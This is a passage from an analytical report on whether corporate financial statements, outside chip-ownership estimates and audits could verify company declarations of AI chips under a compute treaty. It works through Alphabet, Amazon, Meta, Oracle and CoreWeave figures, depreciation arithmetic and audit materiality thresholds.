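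Geographic disclosures are the least helpful. US rules require a company to separate long-lived assets at home from those abroad, and to name a foreign country only if the amount there is material. That might reveal a very large building programme in one country, but not a particular site. Microsoft's disclosure is even less useful here because it classifies assets by the location of the legal entity that controls them, which may be in a different country from the server.

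### A balance in dollars

An outsider can still try to draw up a balance of the kind that nuclear inspectors use, with dollars in place of kilograms. Alphabet's filings give enough for a rough attempt covering the first half of 2026:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net property and equipment, December 2025 | 246.6 |
| Cash purchases | + 80.6 |
| Rise in equipment not yet paid for | + 14.0 |
| Property of Intersect, an energy developer that Alphabet bought | + 5.1 |
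| New finance leases | + 0.9 |
| Depreciation | − 13.6 |
| Property of GFiber, an internet provider that Alphabet is giving up control of | − 7.1 |
| Expected net property and equipment, June 2026 | 326.6 |
| Reported net property and equipment, June 2026 | 321.2 |

The reported figure is $5.4 billion lower than the expected one. Disposals, exchange rates, advance payments and equipment moved into stock for sale could all contribute, and there is no reason to think that anything is missing. Alphabet's accountants can presumably explain the whole difference, but outsiders are left with an unexplained sum that would buy more than 170,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures.

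Even a perfect match would prove less here than in a nuclear plant, because the closing figure comes from the company's books rather than a physical inventory. Agreement would show only that the company's entries were consistent with one another. As in Iraq, anything never recorded would cause no discrepancy.

### Inferring servers from depreciation

Straight-line depreciation offers another way in. If a group of servers cost *C* and the company spreads that cost over *L* years, the yearly charge is *D = C / L*. Anyone who knows the charge and the useful life can therefore work backwards:

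*C = D × L*

Servers that cost $60 billion produce a depreciation charge of $10 billion a year over six years. If the company shortens their assumed life to five years when they are new, the annual charge rises to $12 billion, though the servers are the same. An outsider who missed the change and multiplied $12 billion by six would estimate the servers' cost at $72 billion, which is $12 billion too high.

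The equation measures the average stock still depreciating during the year, not the stock at year-end. A company that began the year with $40 billion of servers and added steadily until it had $80 billion would also report a charge of about $10 billion if it depreciated them over six years. When a fleet grows that fast, an estimate based on the yearly charge is well below the year-end stock.

Alphabet's figures illustrate the method. If servers and network equipment make up 60% of technical infrastructure, their total cost was about $122 billion in December 2025 and $148 billion in June 2026, or roughly $135 billion on average. Depreciating that over six years gives a charge of $11.3 billion for the half-year. The actual charge for all property was $13.6 billion, which leaves $2.3 billion for about $150 billion of other assets, mainly buildings and land. Those assets would need an average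 life of more than 30 years to produce a charge that small.

That implied life is possible, because land doesn't depreciate and Alphabet depreciates some buildings over as long as 40 years, but it seems a little long for a group that includes data-centre fittings. Some of the servers may already be fully depreciated after six years and no longer add to the charge. The true share of servers may also be nearer 57% than 60%, which would shorten the implied life of everything else by several years. The public figures aren't detailed enough to confirm either explanation.

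The start dates in the internal depreciation schedule show which blocks of cost are still being depreciated and which have finished. A verifier could also compare the schedule with a declaration. If the declaration lists no new chips at a site in 2026, but the schedule shows $2 billion of servers starting there in March, someone would have to explain what those servers are. Depreciation would then be evidence of whether the declaration is complete, provided that the company had recorded the equipment honestly.

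### Changes of useful life

The large US companies have repeatedly changed how long they expect their servers to last. In 2020, three or four years was normal. Microsoft moved from four years to six in its financial year beginning July 2022. Alphabet made the same change in January 2023, which cut its depreciation for that year by $3.9 billion. Amazon reached six years in January 2024.

A year later, Amazon partly reversed course, cutting the life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to faster development of technology, particularly in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers from five years to 5.5. The two companies buy broadly similar machines, so their opposite decisions are hard to explain by how long the hardware physically lasts. Useful life is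 a company's judgement of how long it will want to keep a machine, which depends on its plans as well as on wear.

An announced change in useful life can still help an outsider estimate what the affected equipment cost. Amazon's move from six years to five added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025. When a company shortens an asset's life, it spreads the remaining carrying amount over the remaining years. For equipment that cost *S* and was *a* years old at the time, Amazon's change increases the yearly charge by *S* / (6 × (5 − *a*)). The affected equipment therefore cost about $42 billion if it was new on 1 January 2025, or about $25 billion if it was already two years old. But Amazon's figure also includes equipment bought during the year. If all the equipment had arrived evenly over 2025, it would have added only half a year's extra charge on average, and its cost would be about $84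 billion.

So the group cost between $25 billion and $84 billion on these assumptions. Amazon doesn't say that the group is all AI hardware, or that it includes all of the company's AI hardware. An estimate this wide is of little use for counting chips, and might only help to catch a company whose declaration implied that it had almost no recent equipment.

### Michael Burry's complaint

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation. He argued that they were buying Nvidia hardware with a product cycle of two to three years but spreading its cost over much longer periods, which made their profits look too high. He estimated the understatement at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

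Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts that its customers depreciate their machines over four to six years because the machines last that long. It said customers were still heavily using its A100 processor, released in 2020. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, also said that its A100s were fully booked. Burry answered that using an old machine doesn't mean it is profitable, since a company may keep one running because it has nothing better available.

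The dispute over useful life matters much less to a verifier than to investors, because neither side doubts that the machines exist. On a three-year life, the $60 billion of servers in the earlier example would produce a depreciation charge of $20 billion a year instead of $10 billion, and their carrying amount would fall to zero in half the time, but their gross cost would still be $60 billion. Anyone using the accounts as physical evidence should therefore start from gross cost and treat net property and depreciation with more caution, since both change whenever the company revises its estimate of useful life.

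If Nvidia is right in its reply to Burry, many chips will keep working after they are fully depreciated. A server that started work in mid-2020 on a six-year schedule reached a carrying amount of zero in mid-2026. It may still be training or running models, and it would count towards a treaty limit on computing power whether or not it earned a profit. The much larger purchases of 2023 and 2024 will reach the same age from 2029 onwards, and companies could then own hundreds of thousands of working chips that add nothing to their depreciation or net property. Those chips would still appear in the register and in gross cost unless the company had removed them from its records.

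## Estimating chip numbers from published spending

A foreign verifier who can't see the register has to work from the spending totals in a company's filings. The calculation is short:

*chips = capex × share spent on AI chips ÷ cost per chip*

*H100-equivalents = chips × computing power of one chip ÷ computing power of an H100*

If a company spends $10 billion in a year and puts 40% of it into AI chips at $25,000 each, it buys 160,000 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, the company has added 400,000 H100-equivalents.

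Companies routinely publish their capital spending, but not the share spent on AI chips or the price paid per chip. Outsiders have to estimate both, and an error in either changes the estimated chip count. For example, if they assume a 40% share when the true share was 30%, they would estimate 160,000 chips for a company that bought 120,000. An honest declaration of 120,000 would then appear to omit 40,000 chips.

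### Where the inputs come from

Capex is the most certain input, although companies define it differently when they talk to investors. Some include finance leases, which let a company pay for equipment over time and treat it much like a purchase. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, avoids this problem by adding cash purchases and new finance leases from each company's filings.

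The share spent on chips is much harder to estimate. According to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*, Alphabet's finance chief said in October 2025 that about 60% of the previous quarter's capex had gone to servers and the rest to data centres and networking equipment. S&P Global (2026) gives the same split for Alphabet's planned spending in 2026. The share spent on AI chips must be lower than 60%, because some of the servers have no AI chips and those that do also contain ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much lower it is.

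Chip prices depend on who is buying, when, and what comes with the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million processors of its Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was nearer $126 billion, which suggests an average of about $30,000. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the eight processors in an H100 server at $24,000 each, but the whole server at about $34,000 per processor. Dividing spending on bare chips by the whole-server price would undercount the chips by about 30%.

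Converting chips to H100-equivalents also requires an agreed rule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues compares their 16-bit speeds. The two rules give the same result for a chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. But when a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed, so a chip that counts as one H100-equivalent under the treaty might count as only half of one in Epoch AI's data.

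### Working from the seller's revenue

Most of the difficulty lies in the share of capex that goes to chips, and an estimate can largely avoid it by starting with the seller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this to estimate who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. For Nvidia's chips, the method has five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's published revenue from computing hardware.
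2. Divide it among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each part by an estimated price to get a number of chips.
4. Share the chips among buyers according to how much of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from each.
5. Check the result against the buyers' capex.

Huang's announcement provides a test of the first three steps. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper processors and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, again excluding China. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only about 2%, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 processors too low. The Hopper comparison is also a weaker test because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's figures.

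The fourth step uses Nvidia's disclosures to investors of roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. Nvidia put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50% for most of 2025. Epoch AI takes this category to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so adding Meta would bring the top five customers' share to around 60%. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia switched to a category that included Meta and reported slightly over 50%. The five companies' share had therefore fallen, which a comparison of the two percentages would miss without checking the definitions.

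Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for each company, so Epoch AI combines estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. It then adjusts them to fit Nvidia's totals.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

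These shares are uncertain even for 2024. Meta said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper processors by December. Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed whether it had followed its plan, so the gap of 116,000 processors remains unexplained.

### How capex changed Meta's share

Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their capex offers a better check on chip estimates than that of Google or Amazon. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, but this implied that Nvidia equipment made up a smaller proportion of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed unlikely because Meta's spending was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. With a share of 13% to 14%, the proportion of capex going to Nvidia rises slightly, so Epoch AI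 settled on about 13%.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so each percentage point is worth $2 billion. The adjustment, made because a trend looked wrong, therefore gives Meta another $4 billion of equipment, including roughly 100,000 Blackwell processors.

The adjustment may still be right, but capex doesn't settle whether it is. Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases directly from each company's total capex, which gave about 11% for Meta, the figure it had just moved away from, and 18% for Microsoft instead of 21%. It regards these results as consistent with the analysts' estimates, but they are consistent only because the uncertainty is wide enough to include both.

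### Correcting for discounts

Large buyers pay less per chip, so dividing their spending by the average market price undercounts their chips. Let *P* be the full price, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the chips sold. A hyperscaler pays *P*(1 − *d*). The average across all buyers is

*hP*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*P* = *P*(1 − *hd*)

To correct the count, Epoch AI multiplies it by the ratio of the average price to the hyperscaler's price:

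*(1 − hd) / (1 − d)*

If a chip's full price is $30,000 and hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, a hyperscaler pays $27,000 per chip and the market average is $28,500. A hyperscaler that spends $27 million gets 1,000 chips, but dividing its spending by the average price gives 947. The estimate should therefore be multiplied by 1.056, or by 1.026 if the discount is 5%. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5% to 10%, a range that changes the estimate by about 14,000 chips for a company with half a million.

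### The ownership estimates

Epoch AI's main estimates for the end of 2025 follow, with intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its simulations.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all AI chips | about 5 million | – |
| Google, TPUs only | almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million |
| CoreWeave, chips in operation | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 |
| xAI, two Memphis data centres | about 550,000 | – |

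Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, so Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held about 46% between them, or some 9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says that where the table gives no interval, it has no probability model for the figure, so those estimates are no more certain than the others.

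The intervals also do not account for simple mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI publishes its corrections, but this one was equivalent to 62,500 clusters of the size that the draft treaty would require states to declare.

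### Google's two million chips

Google doesn't publish the number of TPUs it makes, and until 2026 it had no outside buyers whose payments might reveal a price. Epoch AI therefore starts with the accounts of Broadcom, the supplier that turns Google's designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. The company told investors that custom processors made up about 65% of this revenue in one quarter, and networking chips the rest. If that share held all year, custom processors brought in about $13 billion. Google probably accounted for around 90% of that, or about $12 billion. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion.

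Epoch AI also reaches $12–13 billion by estimating that Google spent $7–7.5 billion on TPUs in 2024 and raising that by 75%, the growth in Google's total capex. This assumes that TPU spending grew at the same rate as total capex. Because the estimate already depends on capex growth, capex can't be used as an independent check on it.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 50% the price is $2,000, and at 65% it is nearly $2,900. Broadcom's margin is also an estimate, and for the same spending, assuming 50% instead of 65% would raise the number of chips by more than 40%.

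For 2025, the figures fit together like this:

*$91 billion × 13.7% ÷ $6,250 ≈ 2 million chips*

The chips took about a seventh of capex, roughly $12.5 billion, and cost a little over $6,000 each on average. The neat result doesn't confirm anything, because Epoch AI got its 2 million by dividing the same spending by its estimated prices. The formula is more useful for seeing how much each input matters:

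| Assumption changed | TPUs bought in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million |
| Capex of $93 billion | 2.04 million |
| $11 billion spent on TPUs | 1.8 million |
| $13 billion spent on TPUs | 2.1 million |
| Average price of $5,000 | 2.5 million |
| Average price of $7,500 | 1.7 million |
| Every chip a v6e, at $4,100 | 3.0 million |
| Every chip a v7, at $12,000 | 1.0 million |

Capital expenditure, the only input that Alphabet publishes, hardly affects the result. The mix of chip versions matters most, and Epoch AI bases it largely on conversations with experts. When Epoch AI (2026) revised the mix and Broadcom's margins in January, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%. A treaty that limited computing power would therefore depend heavily on information that is missing from Google's and Broadcom's accounts.

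Spending can also rise without a matching rise in chip numbers, because the average price per chip changes from year to year. On Epoch AI's rounded figures, Google received about 2 million TPUs in both 2024 and 2025, but spent about 70% more on them in 2025 because it was buying more expensive and more powerful chips. Assuming a constant price would have given an estimate of about 3.4 million for 2025.

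An old ratio can mislead even more in 2026. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter alone was $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. At the 2025 share and average price, that would buy 1.1 million TPUs. If they were all v7 chips at $12,000 each, the same spending would buy 590,000.

### Why total spending is only a loose upper limit

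Capex sets, at best, a loose upper limit on how many chips a company bought. If Google had spent its entire $91 billion on TPUs at $6,250 each, it would have bought 14.6 million, seven times Epoch AI's estimate. The 60% that went to servers would have bought at most 8.7 million, still more than four times the estimate.

These limits are so high because AI chips are only part of what Google buys. Google accounts for 9% of Nvidia's revenue, which implies that it spent about $18 billion on Nvidia equipment in 2025, more than on its own TPUs. Spending on the two together comes to about $30 billion, a third of Google's capex. The rest has to cover ordinary servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI's cost model for a large AI data centre also includes land, substations and long-distance cables.

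Published spending also does not set a strict limit on chip numbers, because cash capex can lag behind deliveries and may leave out leased chips and the TPUs that Google now buys to sell to outside customers.

A more basic problem is that an upper bound can only expose a declaration that is too high, but a party that wants to evade a limit will declare too few chips. If Google declared that it had bought 20 million TPUs in 2025, a verifier could see that it hadn't spent enough money to buy that many. But suppose Google bought 2 million and declared 1.5 million. The missing 500,000 would have cost about $3.1 billion, or 3.4% of its capex, and an outsider couldn't tell whether Google had spent that money on chips or on construction.

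To catch this, a verifier needs a lower limit on the number of chips the company bought. The verifier can't derive one from total capex without knowing the most that the company could have spent on other things. Amazon, for example, has the highest capex of the hyperscalers, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Oracle's chip purchases should be easier to estimate, because it leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capex pays for equipment inside them. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounts for 7–8% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $15 billion, but Oracle's capex over roughly the same year was about $35 billion. Some of the difference must have gone on other server parts, networking and chips from other makers. Oracle may also have bought more from Nvidia than Epoch AI estimates. At about $40,000 a processor, each extra $1 billion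 would have bought another 25,000 processors.

Suppliers' accounts are better for setting a lower limit, because somebody must have received the chips that brought in the revenue. If Broadcom earned $12 billion from TPUs and Google declared only $6 billion worth, Google would have to explain where the rest went. In Epoch AI's method, the evidence that a declaration is complete therefore comes mostly from suppliers, and only a little comes from the buyer's capex.

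### CoreWeave as a test

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia processors, is close to ideal for an outside estimate because almost all its business is AI computing and it has published a count of its processors. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave, in a filing before its 2025 share listing, gave a total of 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts (MW) of power capacity at the end of 2024. A year earlier, it had 53,000 processors and 70 MW.

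CoreWeave therefore added 197,000 processors and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per processor. Nearly all the processors were H100s or H200s. Epoch AI's separate calculation from the power rating of an H100 server gives nearly the same figure, 1,454 watts.

In 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter but stopped giving a processor count. Capacity rose to 850 MW by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay for installation, and used a figure of about 2,100 to 2,300 watts per Blackwell processor. It estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 processors, with an interval of 237,000 to 258,000, bringing the total in operation to about 497,000.

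Epoch AI then checked its estimate in two ways. First, it assumed that CoreWeave rented out H100s and H200s for $2 an hour and Blackwell processors for $3, and that customers used them 80% of the time. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Second, Epoch AI took the ratio of computing power to electrical power at a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and applied it to 850 MW. This gives 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% below the main estimate of 781,000.

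The revenue check is more valuable because it is based on money that CoreWeave's customers had to pay, but it isn't very precise. If customers used the processors 72% of the time instead of 80%, CoreWeave would have needed 11% more of them to earn the same revenue. The Abilene check uses the same 850 MW figure as the main estimate, so it could not show whether that figure was false.

The full width of CoreWeave's interval is only 6% of the estimate, compared with about 36% for Google's TPUs. About half of CoreWeave's count comes directly from its disclosure. Epoch AI infers the rest from CoreWeave's power capacity, which the company uses almost entirely for AI processors of a few well-documented types. For Google, Epoch AI has to estimate the spending on TPUs, their price and the mix of versions. Google's total power use would be less informative because it includes search, video and ordinary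 cloud servers.

Even so, the published interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts measure only the power available to computing equipment. If they also included cooling and other building systems, which typically add 14%, CoreWeave might have added up to 30,000 fewer processors in 2025, putting the count well below the bottom of the interval. Estimates of chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed are even less reliable. Epoch AI gives 79,000 processors in storage, but its total of about 520,000 leaves room for only 23,000. The 79,000 figure may be in H100-equivalents.

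Capex would have been a poor substitute for these power figures. CoreWeave expected to spend $30–35 billion in 2026 while adding about 850 MW, enough for about 376,000 of the latest Blackwell processors. That is $80,000 to $93,000 per processor, around twice what Epoch AI thinks one costs. Some of the money may be for later years or newer chips. But an outsider who assumed that a pure AI company spends nearly everything on chips could easily have doubled the estimated number of processors.

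### How many chips could go missing

An omission of 5,000 H100s, which is within the range Baker and colleagues consider for a declaration threshold, would be undetectable at any of these companies. An omission of 50,000 would probably be noticeable at CoreWeave, provided that the company reported its power capacity truthfully.

Public evidence is consistent with Microsoft accounting for either 18% or 21% of Nvidia's revenue. The difference is about $6 billion, enough to buy roughly 140,000 Blackwell processors, or 350,000 H100-equivalents. Google could hide more. If its TPUs actually amount to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, it could leave out 700,000 and declare 3.2 million, which is still within Epoch AI's interval.

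Many of the errors in these estimates are shared across companies, so they don't cancel when the estimates are added together. If Epoch AI's Nvidia prices are 5% too high, its chip counts are about 5% too low for nearly every buyer. These errors accumulate, as they do when a plutonium plant measures its material in a badly calibrated tank.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips suggests caution about the intervals too. Epoch AI first estimated, partly from satellite images of Amazon's data centres, that the company had 2.5 million. Amazon then announced 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. This was sensible, as Amazon had no obvious reason to understate its success to investors. Under a treaty, however, Amazon might have a reason to understate its holdings, so a verifier couldn't resolve a disagreement of 1.1 million chips by accepting the inspected company's own number.

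Outside estimates are much better at exposing very large omissions than small ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, so a US declaration of 7 million for them would be very hard to defend. A verifier could also question a company whose declared stock stayed flat while its suppliers' sales to it doubled. But roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to smaller cloud companies and other owners for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. Until those owners file their own declarations, a hyperscaler could claim that the missing chips had gone to one of them.

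## What an audit tests and how precisely

Unlike outside estimators, an auditor can see the fixed-asset register, the invoices behind it and, on request, the servers themselves. Every company that files a 10-K has to hire an auditor. A verifier could reasonably rely on the auditor's work instead of repeating it, but only if auditors look for the errors that worry a verifier and look closely enough to find them.

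### How auditors test property and equipment

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, writes the standards for audits of listed companies. When managers publish accounts, they make five kinds of claim about the contents, which the PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists as "assertions". For servers, they work roughly like this:

| Assertion | What the company claims | A typical test |
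|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The servers in the accounts exist, and the purchases happened | Choose entries in the register and look for the machines |
| Completeness | The accounts include every server they should | Choose payments or deliveries and look for them in the register |
| Valuation or allocation | Costs and depreciation are right | Read invoices, recalculate depreciation, question useful lives |
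| Rights and obligations | The company owns or controls the servers | Read purchase and lease contracts |
| Presentation and disclosure | The servers appear in the right line, with the right notes | Compare the register's descriptions with the published categories |

The audit assertion of existence corresponds closely to the correctness of a compute declaration, and completeness means much the same in an audit as in a declaration. The important difference is that auditors test existence and completeness in dollars.

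An auditor usually starts with last year's closing balance, which it has already audited, and tests what changed. For each addition it selects, it reads the order, delivery record and invoice, then checks the cost and the date depreciation began. Under US standards, auditors are generally expected to attend a company's count of goods held for sale, but there is no such rule for equipment in use, so the auditor decides whether to inspect any servers.

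The documents deserve some caution because a government that forged supplier invoices competently would give auditors no sign of the forgery. The PCAOB ranks evidence from independent sources above evidence from inside the company, but it does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must do more work if something suggests a forgery.

Auditors also test the company's controls, the routines meant to prevent or catch errors, such as the three-way match of order, delivery and invoice. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess these controls every year, and requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on them. The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* requires a listed company's controls to provide reasonable assurance that somebody compares the recorded assets with the existing ones "at reasonable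 intervals" and acts on any differences. This comparison, which matters particularly to a verifier, is the nearest thing in US company law to the physical inventory at a nuclear plant, although the company chooses the interval and how much detail to record.

If a control depends on a computer-generated report, the auditor must also test the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). For instance, a company might count its racks against a list printed from the register. The list is complete for this purpose if it includes everything in the system, even though a rack that nobody entered would be missing from both.

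In February 2026, the audit firm EY gave Alphabet clean opinions on its 2025 accounts and on its controls. Auditors must also report critical audit matters, which are issues that concern material items and required especially difficult judgement. EY reported only one, about possible losses from lawsuits and investigations. EY did not report servers as a critical audit matter, although Alphabet lists the useful lives of its equipment among its critical accounting estimates.

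EY describes its work on Alphabet's lawsuits, which included reading lawyers' letters and meeting Alphabet's legal staff, but gives no comparable description for $246.6 billion of property and equipment. The public therefore can't tell how EY tested these assets. This doesn't mean EY neglected them, since a server purchase leaves an invoice and accounting for it requires much less judgement than predicting the outcome of a lawsuit.

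### Book-to-floor and floor-to-book checks

In a book-to-floor check, the auditor picks an entry from the register and looks for the rack it describes. If the rack isn't there, the company has recorded an asset that doesn't exist. In a floor-to-book check, the auditor picks a rack in the building and looks for its entry in the register. If there is no entry, the company has failed to record an asset it holds.

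Investors lose money more often when a company overstates its assets than when it understates them. Managers who want to report higher profits have a reason to invent servers or keep scrapped ones on the books, but little reason to hide working ones. When auditors check property, they therefore look hardest for entries with no matching asset, and book-to-floor checks suit that purpose well. A company that wanted to evade a chip limit would instead keep real servers off the books.

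More book-to-floor checks wouldn't solve this. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, says that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones. An auditor could locate all 10,000 racks in a register and still miss one that was never recorded. The standard's remedy is to sample a different source in which the omitted items would appear. For example, to look for purchases missing from a company's recorded debts, an auditor can sample the payments it made afterwards.

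The data-centre floor is one such source. If 2% of the racks at a site are missing from the register, checking 150 racks at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided the auditor chooses from the floor plan and not from a list the company supplies. But the auditor can do this only in buildings it knows about and can enter.

### Where the money went

Double-entry bookkeeping limits what a company can omit, because every transaction goes into the books at least twice, in amounts that balance. If a company pays $1 billion for chips, its cash falls by $1 billion, which its bank can confirm. The company must also record what it received in exchange. It can record the $1 billion as a building, a research expense, or a loan to another firm, but it can't leave out the matching entry.

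If a company's books omit the chips but still appear sound, they must therefore contain a false description somewhere else. This is an advantage over nuclear accounts, in which Iraq's undeclared uranium left no trace. The verifier can start with the company's payments, check what each large one bought, and trace those for servers to the register.

This works less well the more places a company has to hide a payment. Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development in 2025, so recording $1 billion of chips there would add 1.6% to that line. Auditors already do a small version of the necessary test when they check repair and maintenance costs for purchases that the company should have capitalised. A verifier would have to extend that check to research, cloud services and construction, which would require access to individual payments.

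Double entry also covers only what the company pays for. If a government buys the chips and the company houses them, no money is missing from the company's books. The same is true if the company pays for the chips from a secret bank account, but somebody would have to fill that account with money the company had never recorded as income. A private company would find that difficult on the scale of a large AI cluster, but much easier with a government's help.

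### Five per cent of Alphabet's profit

Auditors look for material errors, not every error. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires them to set materiality as a specific amount, considering the company's earnings and other factors, and to look for errors that would exceed it alone or together. It doesn't give a formula, but a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax income. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not object to 5% as an initial step, but warned that relying exclusively on any percentage has no basis in accounting literature or law.

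EY doesn't publish the materiality figure it used for Alphabet, so the 5% here is only an illustration. British audit reports on listed companies state the figure, but US reports don't. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the figures US firms choose, had to use documents the firms had submitted to the PCAOB for inspection.

Alphabet's pre-tax income for 2025 was $158.8 billion, and 5% of that is $7.94 billion. At $6,250 per TPU, the average that Epoch AI's estimates imply,

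*$7.94 billion ÷ $6,250 ≈ 1.27 million TPUs*

That is nearly two-thirds of the TPUs that Epoch AI estimates Google bought that year. If every chip were the newest version, at $12,000 each, the number would be about 660,000. Either number is far too large for a treaty meant to limit computing power.

The auditor might instead use Alphabet's operating income, since $29.8 billion of its pre-tax income came from outside its operations, mostly from gains on investments. Five percent of operating income is $6.45 billion, or about 1.03 million TPUs. The error an auditor could tolerate also grows with profit. Five percent of pre-tax income was $4.29 billion in 2023, and that amount rose by 85% in two years. A treaty's threshold would presumably stay fixed, or fall as chips became more powerful.

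Auditors work to amounts lower than overall materiality because errors that are each too small to matter could matter together, and the auditor won't find all of them. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to set a smaller limit, called tolerable misstatement, for testing individual accounts, and to set limits below overall materiality for separate locations. Firms often set tolerable misstatement at 50% to 75% of materiality. They also list the errors they find, but commonly leave out those below about 5% of materiality as clearly trivial.

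| Threshold for Alphabet, 2025 (illustrative) | $ billion | TPUs at $6,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality, 5% of pre-tax income | 7.94 | 1,271,000 |
| Tolerable misstatement, 75% of materiality | 5.96 | 953,000 |
| Tolerable misstatement, 50% of materiality | 3.97 | 635,000 |
| Clearly trivial, 5% of materiality | 0.40 | 64,000 |

An error of 60,000 TPUs might not even go on the auditor's list. Alphabet's $7.94 billion is 3.2% of its net property and equipment. Measurement error at a plutonium plant is only about 1%, and inspectors there already struggle to detect when one bomb's worth of material is missing.

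Some ways of hiding servers affect profit less than others, which makes the true tolerance hard to pin down. If a company charges $1 billion of new servers to research, its profit for the year falls by almost $1 billion. If it records them as a building with a life of 40 years instead of six, the yearly depreciation is too low by

*$1 billion × (1/6 − 1/40) ≈ $142 million*

Alphabet would have to misdescribe about $56 billion of servers to change its profit by $7.94 billion. An auditor would surely notice a much smaller error, because the SEC staff expect companies and auditors to consider each line and subtotal as well as profit. Still, an auditor focused mainly on profit would worry much less about this error than about the research error, though both remove the same number of chips.

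Under the SEC bulletin, small errors can be material for reasons other than size, which helps a verifier a little. Its examples include errors that conceal an unlawful transaction or affect whether a company complies with regulations. If a state had written the chip limit into its own law, deliberately omitting even a modest cluster might count as such an error. But the PCAOB says that auditors ordinarily can't design tests to find errors that are material only for such reasons, so an auditor would have to take the hidden cluster seriously if they came across it but wouldn't go looking for it.

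The 5% figure is not a reliable ceiling either. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases, managers argued that an error was immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that John White, a former SEC official, told an SEC committee that year that the legal standard helps managers avoid liability for leaving out "an avalanche of trivial information". The location of 10,000 chips is probably trivial to an investor in Alphabet.

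Materiality also determines how many purchases the auditor examines. One common method gives every dollar of additions an equal chance of selection, so that expensive items come up more often. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the number of selections is roughly

*n = 3 × additions ÷ tolerable misstatement*

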